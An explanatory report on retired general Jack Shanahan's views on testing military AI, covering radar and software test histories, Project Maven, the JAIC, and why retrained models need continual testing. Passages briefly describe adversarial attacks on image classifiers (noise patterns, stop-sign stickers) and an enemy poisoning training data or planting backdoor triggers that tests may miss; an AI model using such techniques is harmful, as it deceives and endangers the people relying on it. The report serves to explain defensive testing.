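# Jack Shanahan on testing and evaluating military AI

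## What is military test and evaluation, and who is Jack Shanahan?

Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general. He led Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to military intelligence, starting with drone video. He then became the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). He argues that machine learning systems need more testing than the US military is set up to give them, and a different kind of testing that continues after a system is fielded. In April 2025, he told an audience at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to do this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

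In the same talk he said that nobody in the world is better at testing than the American services, meaning the testing of hardware and of software that engineers develop in a "very linear process". Understanding how both remarks can be true requires some knowledge of how the military tests things other than AI.

During his career, Shanahan saw testing mostly from the side of the people who want a system fielded. At a hearing on 12 March 2019, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019), he said he had run Maven for two years and the JAIC for just over two months. That puts his start at the JAIC around January 2019, though some accounts date it to 2018, when the Pentagon created the center. He retired in mid-2020 after 36 years in the military. Since then he has worked as a consultant and commentator, and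 CNAS's *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* lists him as an adjunct senior fellow there.

### One radar, from test range to field

In the military, testing means collecting data on how a system performs. In evaluation, analysts compare what the system did with what it should have done and decide whether it is good enough for its purpose. Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the user's real need. A system can pass verification but fail validation, as an Army radar called the Q-53 nearly did.

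The Q-53 travels on two trucks with a crew of five. It tracks mortar rounds, artillery shells and rockets in flight and works out where they came from, so that friendly guns can fire back. The Army required the radar to report no more than one false target (a weapon firing where none exists) per 12 hours of operation, to be available 95 percent of the time, and to run for an average of 185 hours between serious failures.

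Developmental testing comes first. It is meant to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply, and to confirm technical performance. Around 2011, an early version of the Q-53 radar was failing every 30 hours, according to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent overseer of operational testing. (DOT&E also refers to the Director's office.) By the winter of 2013–14, the Army was running the radar at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona with civilian crews, in continuous 72-hour stretches totaling 1,033 hours. It did this mainly to check the software's reliability before soldiers used the radar.

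Operational testing checks whether typical users can do their job with the system under realistic conditions. In April and May 2014, soldiers operated four of the radars at Yuma through four 72-hour scenarios, watching real mortar, artillery and rocket fire, while other soldiers in a command cell organized the return fire. DOT&E reported the results in *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar System*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2014. The radar located single shots as accurately as the Army required and was available 99 percent of the time, but DOT&E found it "not operationally effective".

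One reason was that the radar produced too many false targets. It averaged between 7 and 32 every 12 hours, depending on the mode, when only one was allowed. This was clearly a failure of verification, because the radar did not meet the Army's written requirement.

The other reason was volley fire, in which several weapons fire together. The radar had trouble locating rounds fired this way, but there was no written requirement for it to do so. DOT&E had added volleys to make the test more realistic, calling them "a well-established indirect fire technique". The program office replied, in effect, that without a requirement there was nothing to fix. It had a point on paper, but validation is meant to check whether a system meets its users' needs, and soldiers under fire from a battery of mortars need the radar to locate volleys.

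The Army official in charge postponed the decision on full-rate production. The contractor changed the radar's software, developmental testers checked the changes, and soldiers ran a dress rehearsal in March 2015. The Army Test and Evaluation Command then conducted a second operational test in June, according to DOT&E's *IOT&E Report on the AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Radar*. False targets per 12 hours fell from 20 to 0.7 in the normal 90-degree mode and from 7 to 0.5 in the 360-degree mode, but a short-range mode still produced 6.6. The radar could now handle volleys of artillery but not volleys of mortars, according to DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar*. The radar also reported many false targets near an air station, probably because of the activity there.

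So the stages form more of a loop than a line, and their order is less strict in practice than on paper. The Army had contracted for 38 of these radars under an urgent order, and troops overseas were sending reports on them years before the first full operational test. Still, the sequence is recognizable across the services. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes the Air Force version. The Air Force Test Center does much of the developmental testing. A system that fails there returns to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. A system that passes both goes to ordinary units. The service declares an "initial operating capability" when one such unit can use the system effectively. Later, often after several years, it declares a "full operational capability",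 which officially completes development and testing.

Shanahan's disagreement is with the idea of completion. He says that testing can no longer be "one and done".

### What the Director adds

The people who run a weapons program want it to succeed, and the military service paying for it usually does too. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to provide a judgment independent of both. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the decision to embarrassments such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in combat.

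The services, not the Director, run the tests. For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the test plans, sends observers, analyzes the data independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The legal basis is the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". It also makes the Director independent of every Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons, and allows the Director to take views straight to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it, which keeps the office from evaluating work it helped to shape.

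The volley-fire episode shows why this independence matters. A program office with a production decision ahead of it had no reason to add a harder test that nobody had asked for, but DOT&E did. Even so, DOT&E could publish the finding but could not make the Army write the missing requirement. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by more than half.

### A software upgrade that skipped a step

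Shanahan gave the Distributed Common Ground System as an example of software that suits the traditional sequence. Air Force analysts use this network to process and share intelligence from drones, aircraft and other sensors. He said the Air Force upgraded it in "blocks" every couple of years, and each block went through developmental tests, operational tests and then fielding in steps. His account of the design is fair, but one of those blocks went badly wrong at an agency that he commanded.

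DOT&E's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (AF DCGS)* describes the testing of an upgrade called Bulk Release 10B. The 46th Test Squadron ran developmental tests in August and November 2013, found major software faults both times, and recommended against moving to operational testing. The Air Force Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Agency went ahead anyway, although the upgrade did not meet the entry criteria. The 605th Test and Evaluation Squadron ran the operational test in January and June 2014. The new software slowed analysts' work so badly that the agency switched it off to keep its missions going. DOT&E's first recommendation was that the Air Force start future operational tests only after successful developmental tests.

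Shanahan headed the agency from June 2013 to September 2014, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*. DOT&E attributes the decision to the agency and names no individual, so it should not be attributed to him personally. But he had seen firsthand what happens when an organization overrides its testers. He also knew the testers' side, having commanded the 505th Command and Control Wing, to which the 605th squadron now belongs, from 2007 to 2009.

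According to DOT&E, the Air Force declared the system fully operational in 2009 and from then on treated it as a finished product in need of upkeep. But engineers were still developing four separate sets of upgrades, without an up-to-date test strategy or documented performance requirements for them. This bears on Shanahan's later argument because it shows that even ordinary software, with no machine learning, was still being developed after testing had officially ended.

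### How a machine learning model differs

At the March 2019 hearing, Shanahan testified beside Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research. Highnam told the senators that the first wave of AI consisted of knowledge that people had written out as rules of the form "If A, then B." Tax software still works this way. When such a program gives a wrong answer, a patient tester can trace it to the rule that produced it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats rule-based AI as "just software", to which standard software testing applies.

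Developers train a machine learning model instead of writing its rules themselves. In the most familiar form of training, they collect many examples labeled with the right answers, such as images in which people have marked every truck. A training procedure repeatedly runs these examples through the model, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the errors. A model that interprets images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no straightforward meaning that a tester could check against a specification. Testers therefore learn what the model does mainly by giving it inputs and examining its outputs.

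Developers normally hold back part of their data during training and score the finished model on it. A high score shows that the model can handle new examples similar to those it was trained on. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) stresses that the score is a good guide to performance in the field only if the data represent field conditions. No dataset can cover those conditions completely, because the real world is too varied and changeable.

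Distribution shift, which the National Academies call "domain shift," is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. For example, snow, a new camera or an unfamiliar make of truck could each lower the accuracy of a model trained to find trucks in summer footage from one region, even though the software hasn't changed. The National Academies committee considered it certain that fielded models would encounter conditions missing from their training data. Its example was a model that mislabels an object it has never seen, an error that matters little unless someone uses the label to choose a target. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, which produces a new version that also needs testing.

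Ordinary systems also have trouble in unfamiliar surroundings, as the Q-53 did near the air station, but engineers can infer more about how they will behave in untested conditions. Within its limits, an aircraft that flies well at two speeds will probably fly well at a speed in between, and testers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. For most machine learning models, the Department of Defense guidebook explains, no theory shows where the exceptions lie. These models can fail in the middle of the range that testers thought they had covered, as well as at its edges.

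Brittleness is the extreme case, in which a very small change in the input produces a sharply different output. Highnam showed the senators two examples from academic research. In the first, a highly trained image classifier correctly labeled a photograph of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern of digital "noise", the image still looked like a panda to people, but the classifier labeled it a gibbon "with high certainty". In the second, a trained system read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Highnam asked the senators to think of self-driving vehicles, and then of an enemy who places such stickers on purpose.

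Both examples come from image classifiers of the 2010s and are poor evidence of how a current model would classify the same two pictures. They do show that a classifier with a good average score could still make a gross error. Shanahan addressed this at the hearing, where he called Maven's own algorithms "brittle" but assured the senators that each one had gone through rigorous testing before fielding.

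In February 2025 the Department of Defense still listed this weakness, sensitivity to small changes in input, among the main recurring difficulties of testing AI. Its guidebook advises testers to measure a model's worst performance separately from its average, and to look for the worst by red teaming, in which people play the adversary and try to make the system fail.

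## What did Shanahan say and do about AI testing in office?

At a Senate hearing in March 2019, Senator Gary Peters asked the witnesses for their biggest ethical concerns about military AI. Shanahan said the main one was how the algorithms perform, since some fail in ways the military has to take into account. He assured the senators that Maven tested every algorithm before fielding it. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, he called the testing process "rigorous and disciplined" and said it would be even more rigorous for fully autonomous systems.

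The public evidence for this strong claim is thin, consisting mostly of interviews, biographies of Maven's test director, and a journalist's book.

### Maven's first deployment

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work started Maven in April 2017 and wanted it to field something by the end of the year. In December, a team of 12 deployed software that drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings in video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. A few days into the trial, it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). After about eight days, the team had revised the algorithm six times and the software was correct around 80 percent of the time.

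Shanahan described distribution shift without using the term. The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals. He said this was why it was so important to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a real deployment.

This seems slightly at odds with his testimony 15 months later. Each of the six software revisions could have lost some ability the previous version had. If the "rigorous and disciplined" process covered all of them, the testers had little more than a day for each. That was enough time for a basic check, such as running every version on the same set of labeled video, but Shanahan didn't mention such a check.

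The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because "correct 80 percent of the time" can mean different things. Suppose a video shows 100 trucks and the software draws 200 boxes, 80 of them around trucks. It has found 80 percent of the trucks, but 60 percent of its boxes are wrong. So the figures Government Executive reported may be compatible with the claim that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect, which appears in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Accuracy also varied with the weather. In 2024, four years after Shanahan retired, Maven's algorithms reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center.

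The first users, who were special operators, found the software useless and disconnected it, as Kraus recounts. Manson places the deployment in Somalia, whereas Government Executive put it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Somalia fits better with Shanahan's remark about unfamiliar terrain. Manson told Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the early algorithms mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus.

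An accuracy score would not have revealed some of the problems. The software processed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off as it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked everything it could, which distracted the analysts, as Manson explained to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Operational testing with typical users should catch such faults before fielding, but Maven's users seem to have caught them afterwards.

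Maven then sent someone with experience of drone analysis to work beside the operators and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a later raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen, and some of the skeptics began to change their minds.

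Manson also says that Maven at first ran its algorithms "over operations" instead of feeding them straight into operations. That would have limited the harm from a wrong detection. Shanahan called the deployment "prototype warfare". He told the senators in 2019 that the first version of an algorithm was meant to make an operator say it wasn't good enough and explain what to fix.

This suggests reading Shanahan's claim about rigor narrowly. Maven's testers may well have measured every algorithm carefully, and its leaders may have knowingly fielded weak ones. But the senators could easily have thought he meant that the algorithms had met a demanding standard, and there is no public evidence that they had.

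### What Maven's testers did

Maven's first director of test and evaluation was Jane Pinelis, a statistician who had spent much of her career on operational testing, according to CSIS's *Jane Pinelis*. Her team ran developmental tests on models for image recognition, translation, facial recognition and language processing. It devised measures of performance and used the results to advise Maven's leaders on which models to field. She also oversaw operational tests and tests of how well people and the software worked together. These details of her work come from AIAA's *Yevgeniya "Jane" Pinelis*, a speaker biography that doesn't include the date she joined, the scores a model needed to pass or any case in which her team advised against fielding a model.

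Maven does not appear to have published a test report that would fill those gaps. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests since shortly after the 2018 controversy over Google's involvement. Outsiders therefore cannot check Shanahan's claim that every algorithm went through a rigorous process.

Maven may not have followed the standard sequence of tests. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon worked outside the traditional acquisition process to add Maven's capabilities to major programs already in the field. These included the Distributed Common Ground System, the intelligence network that had given Shanahan's old agency a lot of trouble in 2014.

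Manson told Hendrix that the team was "cutting corners wherever they could", a phrase she thought came partly from the members themselves. She was talking about Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day under Shanahan, and about getting software through cybersecurity safeguards and internal checks. By her account, Cukor would not break the law but was more relaxed about breaking policy. She didn't say that anyone skipped a performance test, and the words are not Shanahan's. Still, an outsider would want to see the test records of a team in that much of a hurry.

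### From Maven to the JAIC

In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written statement for the same hearing, Shanahan (2019) said that Maven had put in place "initial templates" for testing and evaluation and for operational assessment, and that the JAIC would build on them with standardized processes. He also said the JAIC would coordinate every Pentagon AI project costing more than $15 million a year and would start to ensure that those projects followed "rigorous testing and evaluation methodologies".

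The JAIC was in a weak position to enforce this. According to Shanahan's statement, it would not control the projects or their funding. He told the senators that the coordination was "not fully in place yet" and that the JAIC had 30 people. By one count he cited, the Pentagon had 511 projects with AI as their main focus in fiscal 2018.

The JAIC had also asked the RAND Corporation, a research organization, for an independent assessment of the department's position in AI. The resulting report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2019), found the current state of AI testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially in safety-critical systems, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense. This finding was about AI testing in general and doesn't show that Maven's tests were poor. But months before he left, Shanahan had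 a blunt warning from reviewers his own center had commissioned.

### How highly he ranked testing

When Senator Martin Heinrich asked about cultural change at the 2019 hearing, Shanahan named "culture and talent management" as his top two priorities for changing the department. The themes of his opening statement were speed, scale and talent. Heinrich also asked how Congress should measure the JAIC's success. Shanahan talked about delivering capabilities, the return on investment and incentives for the services to work with the center, but did not mention test results.

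He also named a different technical problem as the hardest. In the 2017 interview with Government Executive, he said the "PhD-level problem that we have up next" was labeling the data and training the algorithms for Gorgon Stare, a set of drone cameras that can watch an entire town.

In these years, Shanahan mainly presented testing as a way for the military to use AI safely and ethically. He took safety and ethics seriously, but the obstacles he described at the Pentagon were people and culture. His remarks on testing became more ambitious in 2020, as the JAIC moved toward combat applications.

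### The "reliable" principle

On 21 February 2020, Shanahan and Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, briefed reporters on the department's new ethical principles for AI. Explore AI Ethics' *US Department of Defense Officials Discuss Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) records the briefing. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They grew out of a long project by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, with contributions from the JAIC. Shanahan's role was to help shape the principles and then put them into practice.

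The "reliable" principle deals most directly with testing. It requires each AI system to have explicit, well-defined uses, and requires the department to test the system's safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life cycle.

Under these two conditions, testing has to continue even after a service declares a system fully operational. And if a test result holds only for a defined use, moving a model to a new use calls for new tests. On a strict reading, Maven made such a move in 2017 when it took software trained on video of one region and used it on video of another.

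But the principle sets no pass mark or schedule, so its effect depended on how the JAIC applied it. By May 2020 the center had a team working to put the principles into practice. It was also piloting a "responsible AI champions" program, meant to ensure that people raised ethical questions in each product team, according to FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war*.

Testers were also given a part in this. In a post that month, the JAIC said their duties included sorting the situations a system might operate in by ethical risk, so that designers and evaluators could plan for them, and supporting developmental tests of "ethical system performance". The post did not explain how testers would measure this performance.

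### The "gold standard"

The JAIC had begun with relatively safe projects, such as predicting when helicopters would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief. In May 2020 it signed an $800 million task order with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for work on warfighting. Some of its products would now be part of the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In a talk on his last day at the center, Shanahan said that this made testing paramount, according to FedScoop's paraphrase. CSIS's *AI, Defense, and Intelligence* (2020) dates the talk to 29 May.

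Earlier that month, at an event held by the defense technology association AFCEA, he had pledged that the JAIC would be the "gold standard" for AI testing and evaluation, according to FedScoop. FedScoop also reported that the goal was to outpace Silicon Valley companies doing similar work, but not how anyone would measure that.

A post the JAIC published two days before Shanahan left suggests it still had much to do on testing. The center had a dedicated test team under Pinelis, who had moved there from Maven. The team worked with all six of the JAIC's main initiatives and, by its own account, performed algorithm, system and operational testing on every product. But it wanted more testers and analysts, and it had only recently bought a test harness, for the logistics initiative alone.

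A test harness is software that runs a model on a set of test data and calculates its accuracy and other measures. The JAIC used it to evaluate models from outside vendors and to recommend which to field. Testers can put competing models, or successive versions of the same model, through identical tests, which would suit software that changes as often as Maven's did. The results are still reliable only if the test data is good.

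This was a sensible start, and more than most military organizations could have claimed in 2020, but it was far from a gold standard.

### What became of the JAIC's testing work

Much of the work of building up AI testing happened after Shanahan left. *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, October 2021) presented a set of frameworks to help ordinary testers plan tests of AI. One called for "tactical testing", a series of smaller, more frequent tests that each stress one part of a mission and lead up to the full operational test. Another dealt with human users, including whether they trusted a system too much or too little.

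By then the harness had become a joint effort with Air Force and Army laboratories, among others, but Pinelis still listed it among the tools under development. She expected the work to reach the whole department about two years later. She said the testers had made "tremendous progress, especially in changing culture", and that much remained to be done.

The JAIC also tried to make testing easier to buy. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that in February 2021 it invited bids for testing services with a ceiling of more than $249 million. A year later the Army, acting for the JAIC, signed agreements with 79 vendors. The agreements covered services ranging from preparing test data to deliberately attacking models, and any federal agency could use them.

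When the JAIC merged into the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) in 2022, its testing work moved there too. The new office's chief of test and evaluation, Jon Elliott, gave a talk that year titled *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*. Pinelis oversaw testing and responsible AI at the CDAO before leaving. The CDAO also took over the contracts, according to Tradewind AI's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*. Such agreements set the terms for future orders but don't commit anyone to placing them, so the $249 million ceiling doesn't show how much testing the government bought.

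## Why does Shanahan think AI needs a different kind of testing?

By April 2025, nearly five years after he left the JAIC, Shanahan's main argument for better testing was the speed of AI updates. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) records that he made it on 9 April, in an online discussion of a report on AI testing by CNAS fellow Josh Wallin. He argued that the services' usual sequence of tests suits upgrades that come every couple of years. With AI, he said, "these updates may be happening in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

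Shanahan gave two reasons for updating models so often, especially during a war. Without updates, a model becomes less reliable as the fighting moves or the enemy changes its equipment, a problem known as distribution shift. The adversary will also try to corrupt the model. The result could be "worse than not having AI in the first place". So passing a test before deployment is weak evidence of how the system will perform a month later, when either the software or its operating conditions have changed.

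Shanahan acknowledged that much of this applies to any software that needs continuous updating. Machine learning makes the problem harder because retraining can change a model's behavior in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. When a programmer corrects one rule in ordinary software, testers can often work out which functions the change might affect, but retraining a model on snowy footage may alter parameters that it also uses to find trucks in the desert. Testers then have to check the old conditions as well as the new ones, which engineers call regression testing.

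Shanahan's main remedy was to test a system throughout its life, from design through its use in the field. He was more tentative about who should do the testing in wartime. He asked whether an update must always go back to a central test facility and answered, "Not in the heat of war." He suggested that combat units could perhaps have their own qualified AI testers, with a special patch like those of Top Gun graduates, but added, "We've got to think our way through it."

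### The committee he sat on

Both ideas appear in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the Air Force's 96th Test Wing and Air Force Materiel Command requested. Its front matter lists Shanahan as a committee member. The whole committee is responsible for the content, so the study's conclusions are not his personal statements.

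The committee found that the Department of the Air Force could not successfully incorporate AI until its testing was much better. The department had improvised tests for its AI projects and had no standard, repeatable process. The line between developmental and operational testing was also unclear for AI. Nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to fix these problems, so the committee recommended giving the job to a general or senior civilian. But it did not want to discard the old system. According to the National Academies, the basic engineering principles still applied, and a rushed change could damage a test culture that had worked well for decades.

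The National Academies committee was more specific than Shanahan about what testing after fielding involves. Someone has to notice that a model is performing worse than expected, retrain it on the new data, and evaluate it under both the old and new conditions. The aircraft or sensor carrying the model must therefore record usable data and send it back. Many commercial tools are designed for a constant, fast connection, which units near the front often lack. The committee thought these units would probably need computers and trained people on the spot to retrain and retest models, and would later send the new versions to a central system. It recommended that the department consider placing AI testing experts in operational units. Shanahan made a similar and equally cautious suggestion two years later.

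The National Academies also note that most current models do not learn by themselves in the field. Developers train and test them before deploying them. But an undated Pentagon web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes machine learning systems as continuously evolving, which makes fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". That is too strong for most of the models the committee had in mind. Even a version that lasts one day is fixed for that day, and testers could test it with enough time and data.

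The committee did not give a number for how much testing would be enough. For mission-critical or safety-critical systems, especially lethal ones, it agreed with DOT&E that every substantive update needs an operational test, which it called a "mini-OT", before fielding. It expected later versions of a model to need shorter tests in most cases, depending on how much had changed.

### How many trials would a daily update need?

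The following example is an illustration and does not come from Shanahan. Suppose a commander wants evidence that a model gives the right answer at least 95 percent of the time. Testers put it through a number of independent trials, *n*, and accept it only if it makes no mistakes. A model that is right exactly 95 percent of the time would pass with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. To have 95 percent confidence in the result, the testers need that probability to be no more than 5 percent. This requires *n* to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95, or 58.4, so they need 59 trials. A higher standard needs many more:

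| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Trials without a failure | Trials for 30 daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 1,770 |
| 99% | 299 | 8,970 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 89,850 |

If each trial means showing the model a stored image with a known label, a computer can run 299 of them very quickly, so testing a daily update is manageable. But if each trial is a flight or an exercise with soldiers, even 59 a day isn't feasible.

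The test also often rejects good models. A model that is 99 percent reliable has about a 45 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 59 trials and being rejected. Testers could allow one mistake, but they would then need 93 trials. Daily updates also increase the risk of accepting a model that isn't reliable enough. If developers submit 30 versions in a month, each just short of 95 percent reliable, there is roughly a 77 percent chance that at least one will pass. A unit that keeps trying new versions until one passes has much weaker evidence than "95 percent confidence" suggests.

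Testers could save time by relying partly on results from the previous version, as the committee expected them to. But they would have to judge that the update changed little of importance, which is hard when nobody can tell what changed by reading the model's parameters.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations the model will face in use. At 30 frames a second, 59 consecutive frames of video cover about two seconds and probably show the same truck, so they are worth little more than one trial. Three hundred summer images don't test how the model performs in snow. An enemy will also look for the 1 percent of cases in which the model fails and create more of them. For software that interprets images, running enough trials is much easier than getting recent, correctly labeled data from the place where the model will operate.

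### What could a tester in a combat unit check?

The best argument for Shanahan's suggestion is that a combat unit has recent data. The unit's tester could compare the old and new versions on a stored reference set, then on last night's video. The tester could also check that the update works on the unit's own computers, watch how operators use it, and switch back to the old version if something goes wrong.

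According to the National Academies, one developer working on Maven cut the time to evaluate vendors' models from months to hours by using test data withheld from the vendors. But such tools measured a model's accuracy in isolation and did not test the whole system around it.

Other checks would be difficult for a unit to do alone, partly because its testers might not be independent. A squadron that badly wants an update is much like a program office that wants to start production, and a tester who answers to the squadron's commander may find it hard to say no. In 2014, Shanahan's old intelligence agency went ahead with an upgrade against its testers' recommendation. A patch would certify a tester's skill, but to be independent, the tester would probably need to report to someone outside the unit.

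Another problem is ground truth, meaning the right answers against which testers score a model. On a test range, testers know where the trucks are because someone parked them there. In combat, they may have only the judgment of analysts, who can fall for the same decoys as the model. It can also be hard to keep test data separate. The Pentagon's policy on operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires an independent set of test data that testers do not share with developers. A small team that retrains and tests a model on the same week's video could easily mix the two.

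Shanahan treats updates as part of the defense against corruption, but they can also help an adversary corrupt a model, because data collected in a war zone includes whatever the enemy chose to show the sensors. The National Academies point out that retraining on poisoned data could make a model significantly worse. An attacker may also plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it encounters a particular trigger. The committee warned that even the best available tests might not find some backdoors before the trigger appears, so a lone tester near the front would have little chance of finding them.

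Finally, a unit cannot easily test how its update will affect everyone else's systems. At the April event, Wallin asked how drones, unmanned boats and command systems from different programs would work together once operators had a smaller role. In a second report, which CNAS (2025) released in May, he argued that developers will have to program autonomous systems in advance to coordinate, even when they come from different vendors. If ten squadrons each updated their own models overnight, nobody would have tested the new combination. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* lists cascading failure from a single software update among the risks of such tightly connected weapons.

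A workable compromise might be to let units approve small updates within limits that a central facility has already tested, and send larger ones back to that facility. The committee's "mini-OT" for substantive updates suggests a similar approach. Someone would still have to decide which updates are small, and that may not be obvious for a retrained model until it has been tested.

### A dogfight that looked better in simulation

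Simulation lets testers run many trials quickly. The committee suggested that they could carry out a "mini-OT" in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the system. But simulation can mislead, and Wallin gave the example of a DARPA AI program for dogfighting that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. DARPA then put the program in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off. Wallin said that many of the "novel behaviors" that had excited people in simulation turned out to be reasons for the pilots to shut it off and end the test.

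The Air Force's account is more flattering. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights themselves, in which the AI-controlled X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other. Both accounts may be true. The team flew 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so the shutdowns Wallin described could have happened before the dogfights.

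Wallin concluded that developers should involve operators well before operational testing. The case doesn't show whether the maneuvers the pilots stopped were dangerous or only alarming. Either way, the simulator's measure of success left out something that mattered to the pilots.

A separate Air Force Research Laboratory program that also flew AI agents on the X-62A offers some support for Shanahan's timetable. One of its officials said the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, and credited the aircraft's safety trip system. A count of successful flights could hardly justify updating that quickly. By the arithmetic above, even 21 flights without a failure, the number the DARPA team flew, would show a reliability of only about 87 percent, and only if the software had stayed the same. The laboratory's team could accept lightly tested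 updates because a separate safeguard limited the harm they could do. A combat drone has no test pilot aboard, so it would need an automatic safeguard, thoroughly tested in advance.

Wallin also warned against testing every AI system in the same way, because a tool for personnel paperwork needs very different tests and criteria from a weapon. In his report, he recommends that the Pentagon agree on a set of characteristics for identifying the AI systems that raise new concerns (CNAS, 2025). Shanahan's argument therefore applies to some systems more than others. Many military AI systems will never need an update within hours, and 95 percent reliability may be fine for sorting forms but far too low for choosing targets.

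### What the Pentagon's guidance asks for

Testing across the life cycle was already official policy when Shanahan spoke. The manual on operational testing, which took effect in December 2024, requires tests to "keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and continue while the system is in use. It also requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its users. It does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the test procedures are not mature enough. The manual assigns testing to designated operational test organizations, so testers in combat units would need a defined role.

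The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI starts from a similar diagnosis. The Department of Defense says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and that rapid changes to the systems make the problem worse. The guidebook advises involving testers from the beginning of development and replacing separate test events with a continuum of testing. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check some properties of a system.

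The first edition promised that later ones would cover generative AI and say more about reinforcement learning. In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow's *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) invited people to help with version 2, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published that version. That September, it issued a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook recommends continuous testing, further tests after the military has accepted a system, and runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the system in use and steps in if it leaves safe limits. The safety pilots did roughly this job on the X-62A. The guidebook does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, so it would not apply to software like Maven's early video tools.

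Continual testing has support well beyond the Pentagon. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts endorsed it in a joint paper, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Shanahan's remark that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" is therefore probably a complaint about capacity. In 2023, the committee found that DOT&E lacked the resources and expertise to carry out its own plans for AI testing across the department, and the office's staff was then cut in May 2025.

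## Can the military test AI properly and still field it fast?

Shanahan wants the military to test AI more and adopt it much faster. He made both arguments to a Senate forum on AI and national security in December 2023. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, Shanahan (2023) warned that risk aversion leads "toward irrelevance and even obsolescence". He also wrote that testing matters as much for AI as for any other military system, and perhaps more at this early stage. He saw "no inherent contradiction" between moving quickly and practicing what he called AI assurance.

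Shanahan used "AI assurance" to mean test and evaluation, including red teaming, combined with the principles of responsible AI and applied throughout a system's life. For example, testers might measure how often a model finds trucks, but under the Pentagon's ethical principles they would also check that the model has a well-defined use and that operators can switch it off.

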